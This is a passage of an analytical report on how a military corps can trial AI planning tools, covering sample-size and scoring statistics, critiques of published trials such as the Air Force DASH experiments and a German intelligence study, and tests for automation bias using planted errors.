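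The experiment was too small to support the second half of that conclusion. Nine judges graded four packages each, giving 36 gradings, or about 18 for each method. The standard error of the difference is about 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.67, and the 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 points worse than the staffs to 1.1 points better. Even this interval is too narrow, because each group of 18 gradings covers only five different plans.

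Appearance may have affected the grades more than authorship did. The staffs' plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 across all gradings, so the tidied copies must have averaged about 5. That gap of about a point is five times the gap between CADET and the staffs, though with so few gradings it could be chance. Some judges also disliked CADET's long timetables because they assumed officers had wasted time on the detail. In the corps's trial, a clerk should put every plan into the same template with the same length limit.

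The reported time saving is also uncertain. Kott and colleagues put the time per plan at 0.4 person-hours for CADET and 16 for the staffs, a ratio of 40 to 1. Nobody had recorded the staffs' hours, so their figure is an estimate from people who had seen similar exercises. The CADET figure excludes the time needed to enter the commander's outline. The saving was probably still large, but it applies only to filling in a course of action that someone had already chosen.

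A second experiment came closer to a staff trial. At Fort Leavenworth, one team of eight officers planned with CADET and other aids, and another team of eight planned by hand. The plans were of similar quality, and the team with the aids finished much sooner. But with only one team on each side, the difference in speed could be due to the officers as easily as to the software.

### Scoring guides and judges who disagree

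CADET's judges differed sharply about the same plans. A scoring guide can reduce such disagreement by replacing a broad grade with many narrow questions. In the guide that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote for mission analyses, each item covers one point, so a requirement to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" becomes two items. Each item also has a yes-or-no answer and can be judged from the text alone. The most important items add nine points, and the worst mistakes subtract nine.

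For the corps, one item might be whether the plan specifies what the brigade will do if the enemy destroys the southern bridge. Another might be a deduction for treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

Scoring guides of this kind tend to favor longer texts, which have more chances to mention each point. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed their 3,000-word limit, the correlation between the length of a model's output and its score rose from 0.26 to 0.70. A guide can also give too little credit to a good plan that its writers never imagined, so judges should give an overall grade as well.

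To check whether judges agree, the analyst has several of them score the same plans independently. The raw percentage of matching verdicts is misleading because some matches happen by luck. Suppose two judges each pass 60 percent of the items. If they marked at random, they would still agree on 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

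If the judges agree on 72 percent of items, kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' four trained planners reached 0.42, even with a detailed guide. They agreed less on the items about mistakes, partly because a "pass" meant that the mistake was present. Plain wording would have prevented some of the confusion.

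*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum intraclass correlation of 0.70 for overall grades. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between plans. Averaging several judges' scores raises the correlation. If single judges reach 0.4, the average of four reaches (4 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73. Averaging can't remove a bias that all four share, such as a dislike of unusual plans.

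The judges should grade a few practice plans, discuss their differences and reword unclear items before the trial begins. An AI judge can do some of the grading if it passes the same check. The one that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose matched the planners' majority on 78 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.54, but two others had kappas of only 0.43 and 0.34. Officers should grade the items about dangerous mistakes themselves, as the chosen AI judge also agreed least with the planners on those items.

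### How many staffs a trial needs

Suppose the grades that different staffs earn have a standard deviation of two points, as in the CADET experiment, and the corps cares about a difference of one point, or half a standard deviation. Analysts usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance (the trial's power) of detecting one that does. The number of staffs in each group is then

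2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² = 62.7

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data brings the number of staffs per group to about 64, so the trial needs 128 staffs, far more than any corps has.

A crossover needs many fewer. If a staff's scores with and without the module correlate at 0.6, meaning that staffs that do well one way tend to do well the other way, the formula becomes

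(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.5² = 25.1

With the correction, the trial needs about 27 staffs, each writing two plans. The correlation is a guess until a pilot measures it. If it is 0.3, the trial needs about 46 staffs.

When each team works only one way, asking it for more plans helps less than it seems. Twelve teams that write ten plans each produce 120 plans, but plans from one team share its habits and blind spots. If they correlate at 0.3, the 120 plans carry as much information as

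120 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 32

independent plans. Twenty-four teams with five plans each would also write 120, and those would be worth about 55. However many plans the original 12 teams wrote, they could never be worth more than 40. Similarity within a team is an advantage in a crossover only because there the analyst subtracts one of the team's scores from the other.

An army that is about to issue a tool to many headquarters can run a larger trial cheaply. It usually can't equip them all at once, so it can choose at random which ones get the tool first and compare them with those still waiting. Paskov and colleagues report that one of their interviewees considered such phased introductions underused.

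### Writing down the analysis first

Before the trial begins, the analyst writes down which main measure will determine its conclusion, how to calculate it, and how to handle unfinished plans. A trial may measure speed, feasibility, originality and much else. If the tool has no effect and the analyst tests ten independent measures at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Naming one main measure in advance prevents anyone from later picking a measure that differed by chance.

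The corps requires judges to rate plans made with the module at least as highly as plans made without it. Since no trial can prove that two averages are exactly equal, the chief of staff has to decide how much lower the module's average rating could acceptably be. If the limit is one point, the module passes only if the whole 95 percent interval for the difference lies above −1. CADET's interval reached −1.5, so it would have failed this test even though its difference from the staffs was "statistically insignificant".

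*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting a 0.5 percent risk of a false positive, instead of 5 percent, for new claims about AI's effects. Without a crossover, that would raise the requirement from 64 staffs per group to almost 110. The stricter threshold makes sense for a scientific claim that others will build on, but 5 percent is easier to defend when a corps is choosing its own software, because rejecting a good tool would also hurt the corps.

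A trial also needs written rules when several tools compete. Suppose six vendors each offer a tool that produces a viable plan 80 percent of the time, and judges assess 20 plans from each. The best of the six will score about 91 percent on average, by luck alone. If the corps has set a pass mark of 90 percent, the chance that at least one tool reaches it is about 75 percent. The same thing happens when one vendor tries six versions and reports the best. Testing the winner again on new scenarios and using only the second score corrects this. For these tools, the second score would average 80 percent.

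### When only four staffs are available

Most corps will have only a handful of staffs for the trial. With four, the best design is the crossover in the table above, with one staff in each row. Even if all four did better with the module, that would be weak evidence that it helps, because a useless module would produce the same result one time in 16, or about 6 percent.

A trial with four staffs can still refute a large claim. Suppose the vendor promises that the module saves eight hours per plan, and in a trial of speed the four staffs save zero, one, two and three hours. The average is 1.5 hours, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.6 hours. The interval is wide because there are only four results. The corps can't tell whether the module saves any time, but if these staffs are typical, it can reject the promise of eight hours.

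A small trial can also expose a serious fault. If the module leads staffs into an unworkable plan 30 percent of the time, the chance of seeing this at least once in four attempts is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). Four attempts without a failure are much weaker evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 percent.

A significance test will rarely be conclusive with four staffs, so the analyst should collect more detail about each one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points in a task and describing how people use the AI. In a headquarters, observers could score the mission analysis, the courses of action and the orders separately, and note which of the module's suggestions the staff used. If two staffs lose an hour to the same confusing screen, the corps can fix the screen without statistical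 proof.

The analyst should keep the scenarios secret and the scoring guide unchanged so that other headquarters can repeat the trial. Seven trials with four new staffs each would give a total of 28 staffs, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, as long as the module doesn't change too much between trials.

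## What published trials of AI planning tools found

Armed forces have published few trials of AI planning tools, and the headline results are mostly about speed. Some trials also checked the quality of the options the tools produced, though usually for tasks much smaller than planning a campaign.

### Speed and errors in the Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas in 2025. Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first work through a simulated fight with their usual tools to set a baseline. Over two weeks, software teams write AI tools, test them in similar simulations and revise them on the battle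 managers' advice.

Each experiment covered one decision. The Air Force's Transformational Model, a map of the decisions people make in command and control, contains 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

In DASH 1, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers used software written by four companies and an Air Force team to work out which actions towards an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. An official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), gives the organisers' initial analysis. People with the tools decided seven times faster than before. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people had alone and produced three times as many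 valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

The speed gain applies to people using the software, while the other figures describe the software's own output. Having three times as many valid options may help a commander, but the analysis doesn't show that anyone chose a better option.

The order of the runs also favoured AI. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff worked first without AI and then with it. By the time they used AI, they had practised this kind of problem and helped to shape the tools. The organisers changed the scenario between runs, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Practice probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gain, but a crossover trial would have shown how much of the gain came from the software.

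The DASH 2 trial in July 2025 tested tools for choosing which weapons to use against a target. Six companies and an Air Force team wrote the tools, which ranked the available options. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that a single target may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them.

People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who gave the figures, said the AI's plans weren't all completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

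Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure. He said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions, with error rates similar to people's. The public accounts don't explain the difference between 16 and 400. An analyst who hears either number from a vendor should ask when timing started and stopped, and whether the measured time included any checking.

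Checking the tools' plans can use up most of the time they save. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, a tool that produced 300 solutions per problem would give its user 90 unworkable ones each time. The DASH tools ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read all 300, but software that doesn't account for the weather may rank an unworkable plan first. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking the top ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than people took to write three plans.

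The organisers responded to the errors. Claude said that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks, that a system for real use would take longer to write, and that for the foreseeable future people would have to review the plans. Ohlund said that one change to the 70 percent tool's algorithm would have raised its validity above 90 percent. This is a forecast, and new problems might expose new faults.

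Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some answers were wrong because the Air Force hadn't supplied any weather variables. People consider the weather without being told to. His explanation is plausible, but a headquarters could easily leave out the same data, so the corps's tests should include cases where it is missing.

### What 97 percent against 48 percent means

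DASH 3, held in the autumn of 2025, required whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy vessel. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, along with six companies and an Air Force software team.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

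This is the most striking published result on quality, but it's hard to check because the Air Force doesn't appear to have released a technical report. Its public accounts omit the number of plans and judges, what made a plan "valid", and whether the judges knew which plans came from people.

The percentages do imply a minimum number of plans, since a result that rounds to 97 percent needs at least 29 plans (28 valid) and one that rounds to 48 percent needs at least 21 (10 valid). With those numbers, the 95 percent confidence intervals would run from 83 to 99 percent for the tool and from 28 to 68 percent for people. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, unless the plans came from only a few problems.

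The 97 percent is also the score of the best of seven tools, and picking the best inflates it somewhat. If all seven had been no better than people, and each had written 29 plans, the best score would have averaged about 60 percent, so luck in choosing the winner can't explain 97. But the Air Force hasn't published the other six scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical tool beat people.

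The conditions probably explain more of the gap. Ohlund described them in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- Most of the participants had trained for operations in the air, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare.
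- They had one hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.
- They worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and weapons data they normally use.
- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it.
- The company behind the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

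Ohlund defended the design by saying that the Air Force wants its battle managers to handle problems involving every service, under realistic time pressure, and that the training was deliberately outside their comfort zone. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he also said the group had a great mix of junior and senior people. These are good reasons to run a hard exercise, but they don't make 48 percent a fair estimate of what a trained joint staff can do. The organisers could have measured that by adding a naval officer and an electronic-warfare specialist to each human team and giving the teams the tidied data too.

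The company's document preparation also affects the speed result, because "under one minute" excludes the time it took. A headquarters would have to redo some of that work whenever the orders or weapons data changed. An analyst who repeats the experiment should start timing when the raw documents arrive.

The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people announced effects such as airfield closures. Ohlund told Henley that weather wasn't a primary focus, but SIGNAL Media reports that it was a key one. Neither account shows whether the tools had overcome the weather errors of DASH 2.

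DASH is an experiment in teaming people with software, but its headline result compares software alone with people alone. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. Nobody has published how good the plans were after officers like her had revised them.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's model, according to Breaking Defense. Mistakes in any of the other 12 could still spoil a good course of action. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

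All the DASH problems were tactical. A judge can decide whether a plan to bomb a bridge has enough aircraft, fuel and jamming. At the operational level, a plan that has all three may still be a mistake if the corps will need the bridge the following week.

### What the Air Force did next

In May 2026, the Air Force tested three of the functions as a chain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that software from different companies identified possible actions, matched forces to them and generated courses of action. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now do five or six in that time with the tool. But the team had also gained a week's practice. Ohlund said analysis was continuing and early trends again showed much faster decisions.

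Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, adds that the people using the tools also served as expert evaluators and gave developers immediate feedback. The quality and number of submitted plans rose remarkably in the second week, according to Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in the experiment. Having evaluators work with developers is good for improving software, but people who haven't helped to build the software should measure its performance.

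Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, this time with a Space Force member leading the crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the organisers used workload data to support their view that air and space crews face similar demands, but it gives no scores for plan quality.

The organisers don't present DASH as an acceptance test. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his squadron expects to discover things. Finney said the aim was to prove that a process was better, not that one vendor was better than another. The Air Force uses the findings to write requirements for software it may buy later. That purpose is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it also gives a corps reason not to buy a planning tool based on the 97 percent figure.

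### A randomised trial with an answer key

A German experiment has the best design of the published trials, although it studied intelligence analysis, which supplies facts for a plan, rather than planning itself. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's course in intelligence to work with or without AI. They lost one participant for technical reasons, leaving 14 with AI and 15 without.

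The soldiers had to brief an imaginary commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were irrelevant. The AI group used deepCOM, which answered questions using the articles, summarised them, and labelled the people, places, organisations and times in them. The other group used the same screen with an ordinary keyword search instead of the AI.

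Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions and cite a source for each answer, then five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts supplied the answer key by doing the same work without a time limit, which took them almost four hours on average.

The AI group scored 18.2 points and the other group 11.5. The 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 1.8 to 11.7 points. The tool almost certainly helped, but the benefit could have been slight or very large. The AI group's probability estimates were also somewhat closer to the experts', though its members were no more confident in their judgements.

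The gains were clearest on questions with short factual answers. On three blocks of questions requiring longer arguments, the researchers found no significant difference, and they conclude that the benefit shrinks as questions become more complex. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, though it may be right. Two of those blocks came near the end, when both groups were running out of time. With only 29 people, the trial could also have missed a real gain. On one of the three blocks, for example, the AI group averaged 1.7 points and the other group 1.0.

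DeepCOM's search gave wrong answers to two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without any release of gas, where the experts had found nothing. The researchers explain that the search always finds some passage that could answer the question. Newer tools may do better, but a mission analysis is full of questions whose true answer is "none" or "nobody knows". The corps's test with questions that the loaded documents can't answer checks for the same fault.

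Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge most of the trial's other limits. They used only one scenario and only written sources, and their participants were students instead of working analysts. They also couldn't tell which of the tool's functions had helped. Because the experts' answers defined what was correct, the scoring gave no credit to anyone who did better than the experts.

The researchers also suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took nearly four hours and the AI group took 30 minutes. This comparison doesn't show that AI saved time, since the group without AI also had to stop after 30 minutes. One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, though the paper declares no commercial conflict of interest.

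### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment in mission analysis at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built a set of AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and had them write the same briefing.

One agent read all the orders and doctrine and listed tasks, assumptions, shortages and risks. Another worked only on intelligence. A third combined their results into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth turned everything into slides. The fourth agent had no access to the original documents, so it could not detect whether an earlier agent had misread an order.

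The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The two who used agents took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. Even if all 14 students had then spent an hour each thoroughly checking the agents' work, the total would have been only 18 person-hours.

The evidence on quality is much weaker. The article rates the AI briefing by its "equivalence" to the students' briefing, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. The AI briefing scored 60 percent overall and 90 percent when slides that depended on graphics were excluded. The intelligence section scored only 30 percent, because the agents could describe a map of obstacles or enemy positions in words but couldn't draw one.

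Similarity to the students' work is a poor measure of quality. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but on a scale of exact matches, an AI loses marks for writing a better statement and would gain them for copying the students' mistakes. The article doesn't say who scored the briefings or whether the scorers knew which was which. With only one team on each side, the result also depends heavily on who was in the teams.

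Without the graphics, the 90 percent is less useful to a commander, who needs to see where the enemy is and which ground is passable. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which is old by now, so the weakness with graphics may be out of date. Some risk assessments were also missing. Weist and Kepley attribute this to gaps in the agents' instructions, a problem that a newer model wouldn't necessarily fix.

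Weist and Kepley also consider two concerns legitimate: that a staff may accept polished text too readily and lose the skill of writing its own, and that a coherent draft can hide disagreements that officers would have brought out by arguing. They reply that training, human checks and the commander's oversight reduce these risks, and that officers freed from routine work can think harder about the problem. The experiment tested neither the concerns nor the replies. To test them, an observer could question both teams about the mission afterwards and compare how well they understood it.

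### The test behind Thunderforge's 36 percent

The 36 percent figure for Thunderforge also comes from mission analysis. Scale AI advertises a 36 percent saving in "strategic and operational planning time". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an item in Breaking Defense, reports more narrowly that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. It credits the finding to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which it does not name.

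Cutting mission analysis time by 36 percent saves much less than cutting total planning time by 36 percent. If a staff spends 40 hours on a plan, ten of them on mission analysis, the smaller cut saves 3.6 hours, or 9 percent of the total. To save 36 percent overall, the tool would also have to cut the time spent on courses of action, the wargame and the orders by 36 percent.

The narrower claim is plausible. It is modest beside the staff college's drop from five hours to two, and a trial with control groups would be better designed than most of those above. But the test report doesn't seem to be public, and without it an outsider can't judge:

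- how many teams took part, and whether the testers assigned them at random
- what software the control groups had
- whether the 36 percent includes time spent preparing data and checking the output
- who graded the work, and whether they knew which teams had used AI
- what "equal" quality means

If "equal" means only that the testers found no significant difference, a small trial could have missed a real loss of quality, and so could the CADET experiment. A headquarters considering Thunderforge should ask Scale AI or the Defense Innovation Unit for the report before using the figure.

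### How far the evidence goes beyond speed

All these trials report on quality, but they define it differently. In the DASH experiments, quality means that a tactical option could work; in the German trial, that an answer matches the experts' answers; and in the staff college trial, that a briefing resembles the students' briefings. None of the published results shows that a staff with AI wrote a better campaign plan than a staff without it. The British trials concerned a campaign, the invasion of Sicily, but they had two planners and no control group.

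The German trial gives some reason to expect that AI can help the corps's planners find facts. The corps has no published evidence it can use about the quality of finished plans, so it has to get that evidence from its own trial.

| Trial | Level of command | Comparison | Blind judging | Sample | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (April 2025) | Tactical | Same staff, first without AI and then with it | Not reported | Five software teams; number of battle managers not reported | Decision time, problems answered, valid solutions, errors |
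| DASH 2 (July 2025) | Tactical | People without AI against AI tools and people using them | Not reported | Seven software teams, about 20 problems; number of battle managers not reported | Time, number of solutions, validity |
| DASH 3 (autumn 2025) | Tactical | People alone against software alone | Not reported | Seven software teams; numbers of people and plans not reported | Time, share of viable and valid plans |
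| German experiment (2025) | Intelligence analysis; no level specified | Random assignment; same screen with AI on or off | Not reported; experts supplied the answer key | 14 soldiers with AI, 15 without; one scenario | Correct answers in a fixed time, probability estimates, confidence |
| Staff college (2026) | Mission analysis in a classroom; no level specified | 14 students with minimal AI against two with AI agents | Not reported | One team on each side | Hours, similarity to the students' briefing |
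| Thunderforge (reported 2026) | Operational and strategic, according to the vendor | Unspecified control groups | Not public | Not public | Time for mission analysis, unspecified measure of quality |

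## Measuring whether staff rely on the tool when they should

A staff that writes better plans on average with the module may still accept its worst mistakes. The published trials of planning tools give little detail about what people did when the software was wrong, so the corps's analyst has to find out, starting by distinguishing what planners think of the module from what they do with it.

### Trust and reliance

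Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool is good enough to depend on, whereas reliance is behaviour. Porter and Fealing (2022) point out in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that boredom or too much work may lead people to rely on a system they don't trust. For example, an officer who doubts the planning module may still brief its draft if nobody has time to write another.

Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, either by acting on a false recommendation or by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

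Relying on a tool too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, Patriot missile crews let their system fire on two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) attributes this to training that taught the crews to trust the system instead of questioning it. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

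A staff that trusted its tool more would reject fewer correct outputs but accept more wrong ones. Razin and Alexander therefore want testers to aim for trust that matches the system's performance, and they note that vendors have an interest in maximising trust.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Users rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four cover understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five cover performance, such as "The system helps me achieve my goals". If planners give the module low marks for understanding, the analyst can check the training or the screen design.

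High marks are not evidence of safety, because an officer who is wrong about the module's limitations will agree with the statement about them as readily as an officer who understands them well.

Porter and Fealing tested whether trust scores from TOAST predict behaviour. They had 294 online workers sort pictures of bullets and empty casings, either by hand or with a program called Helper, which was right 90 percent of the time for half of them and 60 percent for the rest. In the last part, the workers decided whether to hand each set of four pictures to Helper, and the penalty for each error ranged from 1 to 100 points. On average, people did more of the sorting themselves as the penalty rose. But how strongly a person reacted to the penalty did not correlate with that person's trust score (r = −0.03).

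The questionnaire still has some value. The researchers correlated its scores with people's reaction to penalties rather than with how often they used Helper, and the workers earned only a dollar or two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which leaves about 82 percent of the variation unexplained.

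To find out whether a staff can tell good advice from bad, the analyst needs a test that mixes good advice with advice the analyst knows is wrong. Even a perfect correlation between trust in the module and how often staff follow its advice wouldn't show this, because a staff that trusted the module completely and followed all its advice, good and bad, would score highest on both measures.

### A test with planted errors

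The analyst writes 50 questions that arise in planning and have definite answers, such as whether a bridge can carry tanks or whether a column can arrive before dawn. The analyst then prepares the module's advice on each question, correct for 45 and wrong for five. The wrong advice imitates mistakes the module made in earlier tests. Each planner uses the documents to answer a question, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer.

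The first answer matters because a planner who ends up agreeing with the advice may have agreed all along. Suppose 20 planners take the test, which gives 1,000 decisions:

| | Advice right (900 decisions) | Advice wrong (100 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 720 | 80 |
| First answer wrong | 180 | 20 |
| Planners who switched to the advice when it could change the result | 171 of 180 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
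| Final answer right | 891 (99%) | 24 (24%) |

The planners accepted nearly all the good advice they needed, but when they were right and the tool was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 70 percent of the time. Their overall score of 91.5 percent (915 out of 1,000) does not show this. With only 80 such cases, the 95 percent interval for the 70 percent runs from about 59 to 79 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because each planner contributes several cases.

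Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to test 46 physicians on questions about skin diseases. The physicians adopted correct advice in 64 percent of cases where they had been wrong, but gave up a correct answer in 35 percent of cases where the advice was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this harm.

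The share of wrong advice in the test should be close to the module's real error rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Harvard D3 describes a similar result among recruiters, who checked a visibly flawed AI carefully but worked faster and delegated more with a better one. If half the advice in the corps's test were wrong, the planners would soon become suspicious and seem more careful than they usually are. At a realistic error rate, however, the analyst needs many questions to collect enough errors.

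Writing down a first answer may also make planners more careful than they are in normal work, where they often see the module's draft first. To check this, the analyst can show some planners the advice straight away and compare how often they and the planners who answer first are right when the advice is wrong.

There is no answer key for a whole plan, but the analyst can insert a known flaw and check whether staff catch it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts that followed the plans. One plan contained a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps. The other two were sound, so the researchers could identify people who rejected good plans as well as flawed ones.

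For the corps, the analyst might produce one draft that routes artillery over a bridge too weak to carry it and another that omits that a ferry doesn't run at night. The second draft is important because omissions are the more common fault in language models' mission analyses. Observers record whether the staff corrects the flaw before the briefing and whether it also discards sound parts of the draft. Afterwards, the analyst reveals every planted error so that none ends up in a real plan.

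### When the team does worse than the staff alone

The two acceptance rates let the analyst estimate how the team would perform with a better or worse tool. Unaided, the planners are right 80 percent of the time. When the module is right, 95 percent of the planners who were wrong correct themselves, so the team is right in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 99 percent of cases. When the module is wrong, 30 percent of the planners who were right keep their answers, so the team is right in 0.80 × 0.30 = 24 percent of cases.

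If the module is right 90 percent of the time, the team's accuracy is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.24 = 91.5 percent

Now suppose the enemy feeds the headquarters false reports, and the module's accuracy drops to 50 percent:

0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 61.5 percent

The staff would have been right 80 percent of the time if it had switched the module off. The break-even point is the module accuracy, a, at which the team does exactly as well as the staff alone:

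0.99a + 0.24(1 − a) = 0.80, which gives a = 0.56 ÷ 0.75, or about 75 percent

The same sums show what a change in the staff's habits would be worth:

| Planners' habits | Team accuracy, module right 90% | Team accuracy, module right 50% | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of good advice and 70% of bad (as tested) | 91.5% | 61.5% | 75% |
| Accept 95% of good advice and 40% of bad | 93.9% | 73.5% | 63% |
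| Accept 75% of good advice and 40% of bad | 90.3% | 71.5% | 68% |
| Accept everything | 90% | 50% | 80% |

The planners in the second row have learned to tell good advice from bad, and they do better in both conditions. Those in the third row have only become more suspicious. As a result, they do about one percentage point worse in normal times and ten points better under deception, so the commander's choice between the first and third rows depends on how likely deception is.

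Distrust can do much more harm when the tool is better than its users. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins calculates that recruiters who overrode the better AI cut accuracy from 85 to 74 percent. He would remove people from simple prediction tasks like that one. A corps can't do the same in planning, because no one has shown that a tool is right 85 percent of the time about anything as complex as a course of action.

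The calculation assumes that planners' habits stay the same when the module gets worse, but people can adjust if they see the results. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, workers saw their points after each decision, and those with the poor version of Helper came to trust it less. On average, workers settled into a steady pattern of use after about 15 decisions. A headquarters may not learn that a report was false until after the battle, so its planners would probably adjust much more slowly.

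It also assumes that planners are right 80 percent of the time even on questions the module gets wrong, but a good deception might fool both the planners and the module. The analyst should therefore include some questions based on planted false reports and measure the staff's unaided accuracy on those separately.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing" or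 was still in testing.

In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials with correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. In the trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

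The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but that figure is probably far too high. The comparison uses 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of trials in which cadets had AI advice in the easier rounds. The rejections therefore seem to include cases where people kept their answer because it already agreed with the advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may also have been more familiar with chatbots, because they took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022. Skill at the task may have contributed too, since the cadets got 77 percent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52 percent, although the researchers adjusted for this.

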